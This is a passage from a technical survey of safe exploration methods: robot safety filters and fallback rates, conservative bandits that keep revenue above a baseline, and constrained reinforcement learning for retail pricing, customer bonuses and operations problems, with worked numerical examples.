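| Planning model with safety training | 94–96% | 32% | 68% | 32% | 1% |
| Separate safety network | 44–46% | 16% | 22% | 72% | 7% |

The separate network refused about half as many safe actions at the same error rate, and with it the ball reached as many goals as it did without a filter. The ball also touched walls somewhat more often than with the other filters, probably in part because balls that stalled under those filters could not hit anything. The refusal rates are much lower than the overlap because the real filters can make different decisions within a cell.

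Stricter limits make the differences larger. When the filters may accept at most 0.2% of unsafe actions, the filter with a separate network rejects 28% of safe actions, while the filter that uses the planning model's latent rejects 67%. At a limit of 20%, both reject about 4%.

### Fallback frequency and violations

A robot that brakes at every step avoids collisions but does nothing useful. In the contest against a human, a rival policy trained with a violation budget came close to this. In its ten rounds as defender, it committed no safety violations but never stopped the human. If Wu and colleagues had reported only violations, it would have looked like the best defender.

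Zhong and colleagues argue that developers should report how often a robot uses its fallback as well as how often it collides. They tested several versions of their system on simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects, with 600 runs for each version.

| Version | Success | Collisions | Stuck | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| Learned ranking, no checks | 59% | 9% | 10% | 0% |
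| Random choice, with checks | 31% | 7% | 22% | 12% |
| Policy, with checks | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| Learned ranking, with checks | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |

Random choice with checks caused slightly fewer collisions than learned ranking without them, but it completed about half as many tasks. Adding the checks to the policy alone cut collisions from 18% to 4%, but the robot got stuck more often. Adding the learned ranking as well lowered the fallback rate from 11% to 8%. This suggests that better choices among passing actions keep the robot away from states where no action passes, although the difference is small for 600 runs.

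The fallback rate also shows how much of the robot's behaviour comes from the policy. If it rises after deployment, the surroundings may have changed in a way the policy or the checks cannot handle, and engineers can investigate before a collision. Separate rates for each step of the ladder are more useful than a single total, because a brief stop is far less disruptive than a call for human help. Zhong and colleagues planned to report each step separately but reported only the total.

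Developers cannot work out the fallback rate from the share of candidates that fail. The full system had a rejection rate of 14%. If that is the share of candidates rejected and each one failed independently, all 16 would fail about twice in 100 trillion decisions. A fallback rate of 8% means the candidates tend to fail together, because they all start from the same difficult state and often resemble each other. Sixteen more similar candidates would therefore add little, which is a good reason for the replanning step to make its new candidates more varied.

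## Bandits that must keep revenue above a baseline

A robot's filter uses a model to predict where an action will lead. A company testing a new web page usually has no such model and can learn what the page earns only by showing it to customers. *Conservative Bandits*, by Wu and colleagues, describes a fictional company, Zonlex, that earns money when people click on its website. Zonlex's total revenue may never fall more than 10% below what the current design would have earned.

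Zonlex could test new designs on 10% of its visitors, since even a design that earned nothing would cost only 10% of revenue. But if two designs earn nearly the same amount, the test may take a very long time to find the better one, and stopping early risks choosing the worse one. Wu and colleagues instead let the company explore more as it builds up a surplus over the baseline.

Each design is an arm, the usual name for an option in a bandit problem. Arm 0 is the current design, or baseline, with a known expected revenue of μ₀ per round. The other K arms have unknown expected revenues. If m(s) is the expected revenue of the arm used in round s, the company must satisfy

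m(1) + m(2) + … + m(t) ≥ (1−α)μ₀t

in every round t. The left side minus the right side is the exploration budget. Each baseline round adds αμ₀ to it, and any arm that earns less than (1−α)μ₀ reduces it.

### Confidence bounds and the budget check

The company can only estimate what the other arms earn. After n trials of an arm, its expected revenue probably lies within √(ψ/n) of its average so far, where ψ grows slowly with n and with the confidence required. The ends of this range are the arm's confidence bounds. Wu and colleagues choose ψ so that, with probability at least 1−δ, every arm's expected revenue lies within its bounds in every round. Expected revenue can't be negative, so the lower bound is never below zero.

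Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, has three steps in each round:

1. An ordinary bandit algorithm called UCB proposes the arm with the highest upper bound. The arm is either good or uncertain enough to be worth a trial.
2. The program calculates what the budget would be after using this arm. It values the new trial and all earlier trials at their arms' current lower bounds.
3. If the result is at least zero, the company uses the proposed arm. Otherwise it uses the baseline.

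This is a rejection filter with one draw and a guaranteed fallback. The baseline is the fallback, like a robot's backup policy, and it is always available because playing it adds to the budget. Drawing again would not help, since UCB's bounds do not change during baseline rounds and it would propose the same arm. The filter accepts the proposal only when the company has earned enough, so it can reject an arm on day five and accept it on day ten with no new data on that arm.

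### Nine baseline days for one trial

Suppose, as before, that the baseline earns 100 a day and α is 0.1, so the floor is 90t after t days. A new design might earn nothing. After n baseline days, the company can try it if

100n ≥ 90(n + 1),

which requires n to be at least 9. On day ten, the company has 900 and the floor is 900, so it can afford a day with no revenue. In general, the first trial requires (1−α)/α baseline days.

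The timing of the later trials depends on how quickly the lower bound rises. Suppose the new design averages 120 and, for simplicity, the margin of error after n trials is 150/√n. The table shows how many baseline days the company needs in total before each further trial.

| Trials so far | Lower bound | Baseline days needed before the next trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | 18 |
| 2 | 14 | 23 |
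| 4 | 45 | 23 |
| 9 | 70 | 20 |
| 25 | 90 | 0 |

One good day does not raise the lower bound above zero, so the second trial requires nine more baseline days. After 23 baseline days, the company never needs another one. The number of baseline days required later falls, because the program revalues old trials as the evidence improves. It first counted the day-ten trial as zero, but counts it as 90 once the lower bound reaches 90.

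If the new design really earned 70 a day, UCB would stop proposing it after about 25 trials. The company would need 127 baseline days before the last of these trials, but it would lose no revenue on those days because the current design would earn more.

### The cost of the floor

Bandit researchers measure performance by regret, the expected revenue a company loses by not using the best arm from the start. For Conservative UCB, regret over n rounds is at most of the order

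√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L is a factor that grows very slowly with n. Ordinary UCB has a bound of the same order as the first term, so the second term is the cost of the floor. Wu and colleagues compare this with a simpler method that builds up a large budget first and then explores freely. Its bound multiplies the first term by 1/(αμ₀).

The difference can be large. Wu and colleagues scale expected revenue to between 0 and 1. With four new arms, a μ₀ of 0.5, an α of 0.1 and a million rounds, the first term is about 2,000 if we ignore L and constant factors. The floor adds about 80 to this with Conservative UCB, whereas the simpler method multiplies it by 20, to about 40,000.

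No algorithm can avoid this cost entirely. Wu and colleagues prove that, if the number of rounds is large enough, any algorithm that meets the floor must in some cases have an expected regret of at least

K/(51.5αμ₀) or √(Kn)/7.2,

whichever is larger. Conservative UCB is therefore close to the best possible in the worst case.

Both bounds contain 1/α, so halving the permitted loss roughly doubles the cost of the floor. The next table compares values of α for the design that earns 120, where each day on the baseline costs the company 20.

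| α | Baseline days before the first trial | Baseline days in total | Revenue lost on those days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9 | 23 | 460 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 51 | 1,020 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 291 | 5,820 |

If α is about 1/n, the company can hardly explore. With an α of 0.001 and 1,000 days, it may fall behind by only one day's revenue over the whole period.

The floor sacrifices less revenue when the baseline is nearly as good as the best arm and most other arms are clearly worse. UCB soon stops proposing the bad arms, and the days spent on the baseline to build up the budget lose little revenue. If rewards can change arbitrarily over time, the upper bound on the extra loss from the floor rises to the order of KL²/(αμ₀)². Wu and colleagues do not know whether this increase is unavoidable.

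The lower bound applies even if the company only has to meet the floor in the final round, which suggests that requiring it in every round adds little regret in the worst case. It can add more in other cases. In simulations, an algorithm called Unbalanced MOSS, which did not have to meet the floor until the end, had lower regret because it could explore early, but it fell below the floor in early rounds.

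### Expected revenue and revenue received

Wu and colleagues apply the floor to expected revenue, so the baseline action is always feasible. With a floor on revenue actually received, one bad day can leave a company with no feasible action, as shown earlier.

*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* sets the same kind of floor but avoids the problem by assuming that the baseline pays a known, constant amount, like a bank deposit. The method still works if the amount varies within a known range. Its filter accepts a new arm only when the total would still meet the floor if the next round paid nothing. The guarantee is therefore certain, whereas Conservative UCB's can fail with probability δ.

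In the example, the first trial still requires nine baseline days, but the wait before each later trial depends on the money actually received. If the trial on day 10 brings in 120, the company has 1,020. The floor for day 11 is 990, so the company can try the new design again immediately. If the trial brings in 60, the company needs three more baseline days before the next trial. If the trial brings in nothing, the company needs nine more.

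Conservative UCB would require nine more days in all three cases, because one result is too little evidence about expected revenue. In the paper's simulations, filters based on received rewards used the baseline less often and had lower regret than filters based on lower bounds. The method also works with bandit algorithms other than UCB.

### Learning about several options at once

Testing every option separately takes too long if a company has thousands of advertisements and many kinds of customers. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes each option by a list of numbers called features. Expected revenue is the sum of the features, each multiplied by an unknown weight. Testing an advertisement with a discount and free delivery then also provides evidence about one with only a discount.

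The CLUCB algorithm keeps a set of plausible weights and calculates the budget under the least favourable weights in the set. It uses the proposed option if that budget is at least zero, and the baseline otherwise. In simulations with 100 options and four features, CLUCB always met the floor. The same method without the filter fell below the floor in many of the first 1,000 rounds.

Kazerouni and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of baseline rounds that does not grow with the length of the run. With d features, their proof gives a bound of roughly d²/(αr(Δ + αr)), where r is the lowest expected revenue of the baseline and Δ is the smallest gap between the baseline and the best option. The printed theorem omits the first αr, which would make the bound too low. The bound also depends on δ, the permitted probability of failure. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit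 Problems* notes that when δ is set to one divided by the number of rounds, a common choice, the bound does grow slowly with the length of the run.

In practice, these filters use the baseline much more than they need to. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) tested a version of Conservative UCB that could calculate the budget exactly. It had almost the same regret as UCB without a floor. Most of the added regret in practice therefore came from pessimistic estimates of the budget rather than the floor itself.

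The first of two changes is to estimate past earnings from the total money received, minus an allowance for luck, instead of adding up a pessimistic value for each arm. Good and bad luck partly cancel out in a total, so the allowance can be smaller.

The second change is that when UCB's first choice fails the budget check, the filter picks the option with the highest upper bound among those that pass. Wu and colleagues had suggested using the option with the highest lower bound, which builds up the budget quickly, but the company may learn little from it.

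Garcelon and colleagues tested these changes on 70 simulated problems with ten arms each and reported results for the one in which their method had the smallest advantage. The new estimate alone reduced regret by 43%, the new choice rule alone by 12%, and both together by more than 51%. In a test with joke ratings, where the program had to learn a new user's taste, their method's regret was less than half of CLUCB's.

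### Checking the floor once a month

Because a manager may look at revenue only every few days or weeks, Garcelon and colleagues also study a floor that applies only at regular checkpoints. Before each trial, the program checks whether the company could still meet the floor at the next checkpoint if it used the baseline until then.

Suppose the company in the example has a checkpoint every 30 days. By day 30 it must have earned 2,700, which the baseline earns in 27 days. It can therefore try an unknown design on the first three days. If the design earns nothing, the company is 270 below the daily floor after day three, but the baseline makes up the deficit by day 30.

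A daily floor would also permit three such trials in 30 days, on days 10, 20 and 30. The checkpoint allows all three trials at the start without increasing the amount the company can lose by the end of the month. If the new design is good, the company has more days left to benefit from it. If checkpoints are far enough apart, the extra term in the regret bound can disappear.

The company must be able to survive the deficit, and it must know when the next checkpoint is. If the time between checkpoints varies but is never less than ten days, the program can plan as if it were always ten. If a checkpoint could come at any time, the company has to meet the floor every day.

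### Uncertain baselines and starting reserves

If the company doesn't know what its baseline earns, a cautious program might value the new arm at its lower bound and the baseline at its upper bound. Wu and colleagues show that this only increases the constant factors in their regret bound. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) shows that this approach can still waste a large part of the budget.

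Suppose the baseline earns between 80 and 120 a day, and a new option is identical to it. The floor is 90% of the baseline's revenue, so the option is above the floor by 10% of that revenue, or at least 8. Calculating separate bounds for the option and the floor means comparing the option's lowest possible revenue, 80, with the highest possible floor, 0.9 × 120 = 108, so the option appears to be 28 below the floor. Cheng's method avoids this error by calculating one bound for the difference between the option's revenue and 90% of the baseline's.

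Cheng also adds a starting reserve, an amount by which total revenue may fall below the usual floor. With a reserve of 90 and a known baseline of 100, the company could try an unknown design on day one. The reserve permits a larger loss without providing evidence about which designs are good. Old sales data can improve the estimates, but they do not add to the budget.

Another version of the method rechecks all past decisions whenever new data arrive. Without this step, the program keeps deducting too much from the budget for early decisions that looked riskier than they were. The new estimate can occasionally be lower than the old one, so the program keeps the higher of the two.

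Cheng compared the versions in simulations with 32 options per round, five features, an α of 0.05 and no reserve. Each run began with 20 historical observations, covering either varied options or only the baseline, followed by 200 rounds. The table shows how often each method fell back on the baseline and its average reward as a percentage of the baseline's.

| Method | Fallback, varied data | Reward, varied data | Fallback, baseline data | Reward, baseline data |
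|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds | 88.2% | 100.8% | 94.1% | 100.1% |
| Bound on the difference | 19.4% | 105.6% | 91.8% | 100.1% |
| Bound on the difference, with rechecking | 0.5% | 106.1% | 12.1% | 101.9% |
| No floor | 0% | 106.1% | 0% | 102.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the bound on the difference when the data was varied. With baseline data, that bound helped little without rechecking, because observing the baseline many times reveals little about options with other features. Rechecking with separate bounds also helped little and left fallback rates above 80% with both kinds of data.

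No method with a filter broke the floor in any setting, while the method without one broke it in 16.4% of runs with baseline data. The simulations matched the method's assumptions about revenue and noise, so results with real customers could be worse, especially if customers' tastes change.

### When returning to the baseline does not help at once

In reinforcement learning, a trial can change the state, so a company that returns to its baseline policy may be in a worse position than if it had used that policy all along.

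Suppose a shop normally earns 100 a day and has a floor of 90. A new ordering policy also earns 100 on its first day, but leaves the warehouse nearly empty. The shop returns to its old policy and earns 40 the next day and 70 the day after, before revenue recovers to 100. The trial day adds 10 to the budget, but the next two days remove 50 and 20. The shop therefore needs a budget of 60 before the trial, which takes six baseline days to build up. A bandit filter would allow the trial on day one because it checks only that day's revenue.

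Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) found in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that even defining the floor was difficult. A floor on each policy's long-run average would ignore the two bad days after the trial. A floor on rewards actually received could fail through bad luck even if the agent always followed the best policy. An average over everything the learning algorithm might have done cannot be estimated well from a single run. They settled on comparing the expected reward of the sequence of policies the agent actually chose with the baseline's expected reward over the same period.

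The CUCRL2 algorithm proposes a policy that would be best under optimistic assumptions. It then estimates the policy's long-run average reward pessimistically and subtracts an allowance for the effect of the starting state. The agent follows each policy for a whole episode, whose length it does not know in advance, so the algorithm also limits each episode to one step longer than the previous one. If the budget might run out, the agent follows the baseline for that episode.

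Over T steps, CUCRL2 may need on the order of √T baseline steps, far more than the bandit algorithms need. The proof also assumes that the agent can eventually reach any state from any other under every policy, so no mistake is permanent. It is unclear whether a better algorithm could avoid these limitations. The problem is much easier if every episode has a fixed length and starts from the same state, as when a shop begins each week with full shelves. Each episode is then similar to one bandit round, and the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically with T.

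Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCRL2 on a simulated warehouse with room for six items. The baseline earned 0.565 per step on average and the best policy 0.603. CUCRL2 always met the floor. The same method without the budget check learned faster but often fell below the floor during the first 15,000 of 70,000 steps.

### A floor on every decision

A company that must meet a revenue floor on every decision cannot build up a surplus to cover a risky trial. If an untested option might earn less than the floor, and nothing else is known about it, the company can never try it. In *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, Khezeli and Bitar (2019) solve this by mixing a small amount of an unknown action into a safe one.

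Suppose a company spends its whole advertising budget on channel A and earns 100 a day. Channel B would earn an unknown amount b a day if it received the whole budget. If the company moves a share x of the budget to B, expected revenue is 100(1−x) + bx. With a floor of 90, the largest share it can safely move depends on the lower bound for b.

| Lower bound for b | Largest safe share for B |
|---|---|
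| 0 | 10% |
| 60 | 25% |
| 80 | 50% |
| 90 | 100% |

The company starts with at most 10% in B. As accumulating evidence raises the lower bound, the set of shares known to be safe grows. If B really earns 70, this set can never grow beyond 33%, but the company would not want to put more than that into B.

This is slower than learning under a cumulative floor. If the company sees only its total revenue, putting 10% of the budget into B makes B's effect on the total a tenth as large, so the company needs 100 days to learn as much as it would in one day with the whole budget in B. A cumulative floor would allow that one-day trial after nine baseline days, so the company would learn about ten times as fast.

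Khezeli and Bitar's algorithm, SEGE, explores by making random changes to a safe action, and it keeps the changes small enough that the reward meets the floor even in the worst case. At first the safe action is the baseline. Later it can be the action with the highest lower bound on reward, if that bound is at least the baseline's guaranteed reward. Once SEGE has enough data, it uses the action that looks best, but only if that action's lower bound meets the floor.

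In 250 simulated runs comparing SEGE with CLUCB, the baseline earned 2.24, the best action earned 2.40, and the floor was 1.79. SEGE met the floor in every round. CLUCB fell below it early on, which its own constraint permits because that floor applies to the cumulative total. SEGE's regret grew faster at first and then slowed as its set of safe actions expanded.

The main algorithm in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* chooses from an estimated safe set, which contains only actions that meet the floor under all plausible weights. This set can be empty early on, even though the baseline is safe. When the set is empty, or the data cover too few kinds of action, the algorithm plays the baseline with a small random change. In one simulation with a baseline of 0.50 and a floor of 0.40, these early actions earned about 0.475. Over T rounds, the number of baseline rounds grows at most with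 the logarithm of T, whereas the bound for SEGE grows with √T.

Both methods assume that revenue is a weighted sum of features. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, instead assumes that similar actions have similar results. Suppose a shop knows that a price of 20 earns at least 100 a day, and that revenue changes by at most 5 for each unit of price. With a floor of 90, all prices from 18 to 22 are safe. If the shop then tries 22 and finds that this price earns at least 105, every price up to 25 is safe too.

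SafeOpt estimates results with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a smooth curve and its uncertainty from a few measurements. It tests actions known to be safe that might be the best or might help expand the safe set. According to *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, such methods have convergence guarantees but no regret bound.

A curved revenue function can also have gaps that safe exploration cannot cross. If prices between 26 and 30 earn less than 90, the shop will never try 35, even if that price would earn 110. This cannot happen in the linear problems above, because if two actions meet the floor, every mixture of them does too.

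## Retail prices and customer bonuses under business rules

An online retailer with thousands of products cannot easily run a separate safe-exploration experiment for each one. A simpler approach is to limit the program to prices within the range people have charged before. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) describe such a system in *Dynamic Pricing on E-Commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. From July 2018, it set the daily prices of real products on Tmall, Alibaba's online marketplace.

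The lowest and highest prices from a past period set the limits for each product. One agent, a DQN, picks from equal bins within this range. Another outputs an exact price using deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the algorithm on which TD3 builds. Using few bins makes the DQN treat quite different prices as the same action, but if there are many, most don't appear in the past data, and trying them all on customers is expensive. In tests on past sales, 100 bins worked better than 10, 20, 50 or 200.

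Because bad prices lose real money and Liu and colleagues had no accurate simulator of the market, they first trained both agents on logged decisions made by pricing specialists and older rules. The reward was revenue or profit per visitor rather than total revenue or profit, because the number of visitors can change for reasons unrelated to price. For everyday goods, even revenue per visitor was erratic, so they rewarded the change in revenue per visitor.

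### Results on Tmall

Showing customers different prices at the same time would have been illegal, so Liu and colleagues compared groups of similar products. When the same policy priced two such groups for 30 days, their average scores differed by only 1%.

The first test was a 15-day sale of luxury goods, mainly handbags and clothes. The DQN set discounts of 10% to 90%, in steps of 10%, for 500 products, while managers priced 2,000 similar ones. On a rescaled measure, revenue per visitor averaged 0.22 with the DQN and 0.16 with the managers. Profit per visitor differed more (0.16 against −0.04) because the managers had raised revenue by selling below cost.

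The DQN also sold at a loss on the 11th day of the sale. Revenue and profit then rose for the rest of the period. Liu and colleagues attribute the rise to the low prices, but one such day is too little evidence that the loss caused it. A per-decision floor at cost would have blocked those prices, while a cumulative floor on profit might have allowed them because the DQN had built up a surplus. The loss shows that the list of discounts was not a margin floor, and a historical price range isn't one either if it includes past prices below cost.

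In the second test, the agents priced 1,000 everyday products and managers priced 3,000. Liu and colleagues measured the change in revenue per visitor from the same time a year earlier, with the managers' average set to 1.00. The DQN scored 5.10 in the first 30 days. They then divided the 1,000 products at random between the two agents, and DDPG scored 6.07 and the DQN 5.03.

These scores compare increases in revenue per visitor, so they do not mean that revenue was five or six times as high. If revenue per visitor had risen from 5.00 to 5.10 yuan in the managers' group, a score of 6.07 would correspond to a rise of about 0.61 yuan. DDPG's lead over the DQN may come from setting exact prices, but the two agents also learn in different ways, and the test cannot separate these two effects.

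### Three ways to encode a price band

Suppose past prices run from 7 to 15 and the shop adds a floor of 10. If the price range is divided into bins, the program can mask the bins below the floor. Four bins would have edges at 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15, so the floor would fall inside the second bin. If the program allows this bin, it might charge 9.50. If it masks the bin, it loses the acceptable prices between 10 and 11. The engineer can put an edge exactly at the floor or use narrower bins. With 100 bins, each is only 0.08 wide, and masking the one that contains the floor loses only the acceptable prices between 10 and 10.04.

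Rescaling fits the policy's whole output range into the band. Amma (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing*, uses it in a simulation of three competing sellers. Each policy outputs a number between −1 and 1, which the program converts to a price within 30% of a reference price. For a band from 10 to 15, an output of u becomes

10 + 2.5(u + 1).

Every output is feasible, as with the quadrotor's rescaling mask, but the same output maps to a different price when the band changes. The table shows the effect on a trained policy if the shop raises its floor from 10 to 11 and keeps its ceiling at 15.

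| Price before | Masked bins | Rescaling | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.50 | Another allowed bin | 11.40 | 11.00 |
| 12.50 | Same bin | 13.00 | 12.50 |
| 15.00 | Same bin | 15.00 | 15.00 |

Rescaling raises a price of 12.50 even though it was already acceptable. A floor that applies for one weekend would therefore change almost every price, unless the policy had trained with the limits as an input. Clipping leaves acceptable prices unchanged, but it creates the zero-gradient problem for both DDPG and TD3. Masked bins suit a floor that changes often, and rescaling suits a band that stays the same.

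Some programs choose a price change instead of a price. *Dynamic Pricing in High-Speed Railways Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Villarrubia-Martin, Rodriguez-Benitez and colleagues, 2025) simulates train operators that can raise or lower each fare by up to 25% at a time. The program also offers a menu of 11 fixed changes. It clips fares at zero, but the default settings never trigger the clipping because a positive fare cut by 25% is still positive. Four such cuts in a row still reduce a fare of 100 to about 32, so a limit on each change does not replace a floor on the fare itself.

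### Hard rules, soft rules and conflicts

Retail software often has to apply several rules to the same price. Oracle's *Hard versus Soft Rules* distinguishes hard rules, which its pricing software must always enforce, from soft rules, which the software may override. For example, a profit margin of at least 10% is a hard rule in the document, and matching a competitor's price is a soft one.

If an item costs the shop 9, a 10% margin requires a price of at least 9/0.9 = 10. Suppose a competitor charges 9.50. The software cannot match that price, but it can still take the soft rule into account when it chooses among prices of 10 or more. One common method is to subtract a penalty for the gap between the two prices from the expected profit. A larger penalty can change which allowed price the software picks, but it cannot make 9.50 available. Suppose the expected profit per customer is 0.60 at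 a price of 10 and 0.75 at 12. With a penalty of 0.05 per unit of gap, the scores are 0.575 and 0.625, so the software picks 12. With a penalty of 0.10, they are 0.55 and 0.50, so it picks 10.

Oracle lists legal price limits as hard rules too, and describes a price that breaks a hard rule as "rejected or adjusted to comply". Neither response works if two hard rules conflict. Suppose the law caps the price at 10.50 and the item's cost rises to 9.60. The margin rule now requires at least 10.67, so no price satisfies both rules. Rejecting every price leaves the shop without one, and any adjusted price still breaks at least one rule.

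The company has to decide in advance which rule to relax when rules conflict. It cannot waive the law, but it can accept a margin of 8.6% at a price of 10.50 or stop selling the item. Keeping the old price of 10 would reduce the margin to 4%. If the upper limit came instead from the company's own rule against raising prices by more than 5% a day, the company might tolerate one day below its usual margin, because it could raise the price from 10 to 10.50 today and above 10.67 tomorrow.

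For simple limits on one price, the program can detect a conflict by checking whether the highest lower limit exceeds the lowest upper limit. Other rules need a fuller check. If prices must end in .99, for example, no price between 10.00 and 10.50 is valid, even though those two limits do not conflict.

### Alibaba's cash bonuses

The rules so far concern one product at a time, but many companies also have a budget shared across all customers. *BCRLSP* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for Taobao Special Offer Edition, an Alibaba shopping app that gives customers a small cash bonus when they check in. Customers can claim one bonus a day and have 24 hours to spend it. The system chooses the amounts to maximize the number of customers who return the next day.

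The first three bonuses in a cycle come from a list of ten amounts between 0.65 and 1.05 yuan, and the fourth is 1.72 or 1.82 yuan. A new cycle starts after the fourth bonus or after seven days. An ordinary mask can enforce this rule because the allowed amounts depend only on the customer's position in the cycle.

A value model, trained on past records, estimates how many more next-day returns to expect in the cycle after each possible bonus. To exclude bonuses with little evidence in those records, it considers only those whose estimated frequency in similar situations is more than 30% of the most common bonus's frequency. If three bonuses had frequencies of 50%, 20% and 10%, the model would consider only the first two.

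A linear program then assigns one bonus to each customer. It maximises the total estimated value of the bonuses while keeping the average cost per customer within the budget. The total budget therefore grows with the number of customers. If the total were fixed, bonuses would shrink as the app gained customers.

### Why separate menus cannot enforce a shared budget

Suppose there are two customers and the average bonus may be at most 0.87 yuan, so they can receive up to 1.74 yuan in total. The table gives invented values for three bonuses. The last two columns subtract 0.10 for each yuan of bonus.

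| Bonus (yuan) | Value, customer A | Value, customer B | Adjusted value, A | Adjusted value, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.935 | 1.135 |
| 0.87 | 1.05 | 1.21 | 0.963 | 1.123 |
| 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.22 | 1.195 | 1.115 |

Each customer's most valuable bonus is 1.05, but giving it to both would cost 2.10. Masking every bonus above 0.87 would keep the total within budget, and the best remaining choice would have a value of 1.05 + 1.21 = 2.26. The linear program's solution gives 1.05 to A and 0.65 to B, which costs 1.70 and has a higher value of 2.50. A's larger bonus fits the budget only because B's is small, so a mask computed from A alone lacks the information needed to allow or block it.

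A program could instead track the remaining budget and mask any bonus that exceeds it. This would cap total spending, but bonuses for early customers might use up money that would have done more good later.

The linear program handles the shared budget through a multiplier, λ, which acts as a penalty per yuan spent. For each customer, the system picks the bonus with the highest q − λc. With λ at 0.10, as in the table, it picks 1.05 for A and 0.65 for B. It doesn't need to compare customers directly because λ already reflects the information about all of them.

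The system recalculates λ every ten minutes from the previous 24 hours of data. This keeps average spending close to the target as long as today's customers resemble yesterday's, but it doesn't guarantee that spending will meet the target.

With a fixed budget, a large λ means that customers respond strongly to larger bonuses, because the multiplier measures how much an extra yuan of budget would achieve. If every value in the table doubled, customers would respond twice as strongly, and λ would have to double to produce the same choices. Chen and colleagues instead interpret a large λ as a sign that customers respond little.

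In tests on past data, the full system had a next-day return rate of 37.2%. The best alternative, a model that predicted only the next day's return, reached 36.2%. Another reinforcement learning method, Rainbow, reached 29.1%. Each of the three spent an average of 0.87 yuan.

The differences were much smaller in a one-week live test. The return rate was 50.8% with the full system, 50.6% with Rainbow and 50.5% with the app's existing rules. The company had raised the average budget to 1.60 yuan, which it could do without retraining the value model. With the amounts listed above, an average of 1.60 would require more than 70% of all bonuses to be fourth bonuses, so the app probably offered larger amounts during the test.

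Rawat describes a system at the hotel chain China Lodging Group in which the learned policy set the limit, whereas at Alibaba managers set it and the learned model supplied the values. The hotel policy chose a target for the average discount, and a linear program then allocated the remaining rooms to membership, travel-agency and other rates without exceeding that target. In a 2015 pilot at five of the chain's hotels in Shanghai, revenue per available room was 11.8% higher than estimates based on similar hotels.

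### Constrained decision processes

Researchers usually express average constraints as a constrained Markov decision process. In addition to a reward r, each step has a cost c, and the agent must

maximise E[Σ γᵗr(t)] subject to E[Σ γᵗc(t)] ≤ d,

where E is the expected value, γ is the discount factor and d is the limit. Chen and colleagues argue that this does not suit most companies, which set budgets by the week or month and would struggle to choose a limit for a customer's whole history.

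The standard solution again uses a multiplier, called a Lagrange multiplier. The agent maximises r − λc, so each unit of cost reduces its reward by λ. After each round of training, the program adjusts λ to

max(0, λ + η(C − d)),

where C is the measured total cost and η is a small step size. If the agent exceeds the limit, violations become more expensive. If it stays below the limit, they become cheaper.

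Rawat describes a simulated factory with a limit on carbon emissions. Dirty energy costs 2 per unit of output and emits 3 tons, while clean energy costs 5 and emits 0.5 tons. Switching to clean energy costs 3 more per unit and avoids 2.5 tons, or 1.20 per ton avoided. This is the optimal λ, at which the two are equally attractive. The best policy randomises between them in one state so that the factory emits exactly the permitted 31.35 tons.

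Without the limit, a learning agent emitted about 99 tons. With a multiplier, it ended with a λ of 1.40 and emissions of about 28 tons. At 1.40, clean energy always looks cheaper, which probably helps explain why the agent did not use its whole allowance. Its return was 178, compared with 186 for the exact solution.

Randomising makes sense for a carbon budget, since only total emissions matter, but it can break a price floor. Suppose a shop requires an average price of at least 10 and expects revenue per customer of 6.00 at a price of 8, 5.20 at 10 and 5.00 at 12. If it charges half its customers 8 and the rest 12, the average price is 10 and expected revenue per customer is 5.50, compared with 5.20 if it charges everyone 10. Among these prices, the best policy under the average constraint therefore charges half the customers less than 10. More training would not remove these low prices,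 because they are part of the optimal solution.

A constrained process can represent a per-decision floor if the cost is the shortfall below 10 and the limit is zero. Shortfalls cannot be negative, so their average is zero only if almost every price meets the floor. But the average cost C can then never be below the limit d, so the program can never lower the multiplier λ during training. If the agent keeps occasionally exploring low prices, λ will keep rising. A mask avoids this problem by removing those prices.

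### SafeOR-Gym

In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) tested eight algorithms designed to meet constraints on average, using operations problems such as managing stock, scheduling factories and running power plants. Most of the problems had no randomness, so a conventional optimisation program could find the best result for comparison. They counted a problem as solved to "reasonable optimality" if the reward was within 35% of the best and the total violation cost was below 25, so an algorithm could pass with some violations.

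At least one algorithm met this standard in five of the eight tests discussed in detail: inventory management, scheduling power generators, operating batteries on a power grid, and two versions of a maintenance problem. No algorithm met it for blending materials or for either of the two factory-scheduling problems. FOCOPS, which ARAM outperformed on the robot and bike tasks, met it in one test.

The unsolved problems were not especially large. The blending problem had two inputs, two products and six time periods, and the factory had three tasks and three pieces of equipment. The difficulty seems to come from the shape of their feasible sets. For example, if a machine needs at least 50 kg of material to run a batch, the agent can run one with 50 kg in stock but not with 49 kg. A small change in the state or the action can thus have a large effect, whereas these algorithms improve a policy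 through small steps.

Ramanujam and colleagues conclude that penalties and projection after the fact cannot guarantee feasible decisions. They are certainly right about penalties. Exact projection, however, can guarantee that a single action stays within its limits. Finding the nearest feasible point may still be hard when some decisions must be whole numbers, and the projected action may leave no feasible choice later.

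They suggest methods such as ARAM but did not test them. A rejection filter would fail if power generation had to equal demand exactly, because a continuous policy has zero probability of proposing the right total. An engineer could instead let the policy choose the output of all but one generator, assign the remaining demand to the last one, and check whether it can supply that much.

### Recording the right probability

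A company that uses a filter also needs to record how it chose each price, because it may later use the data to evaluate another policy. Both Alibaba studies tested policies on past data by keeping only the records in which the logged decision was the same as the new policy's choice, or close to it, and averaging the results.

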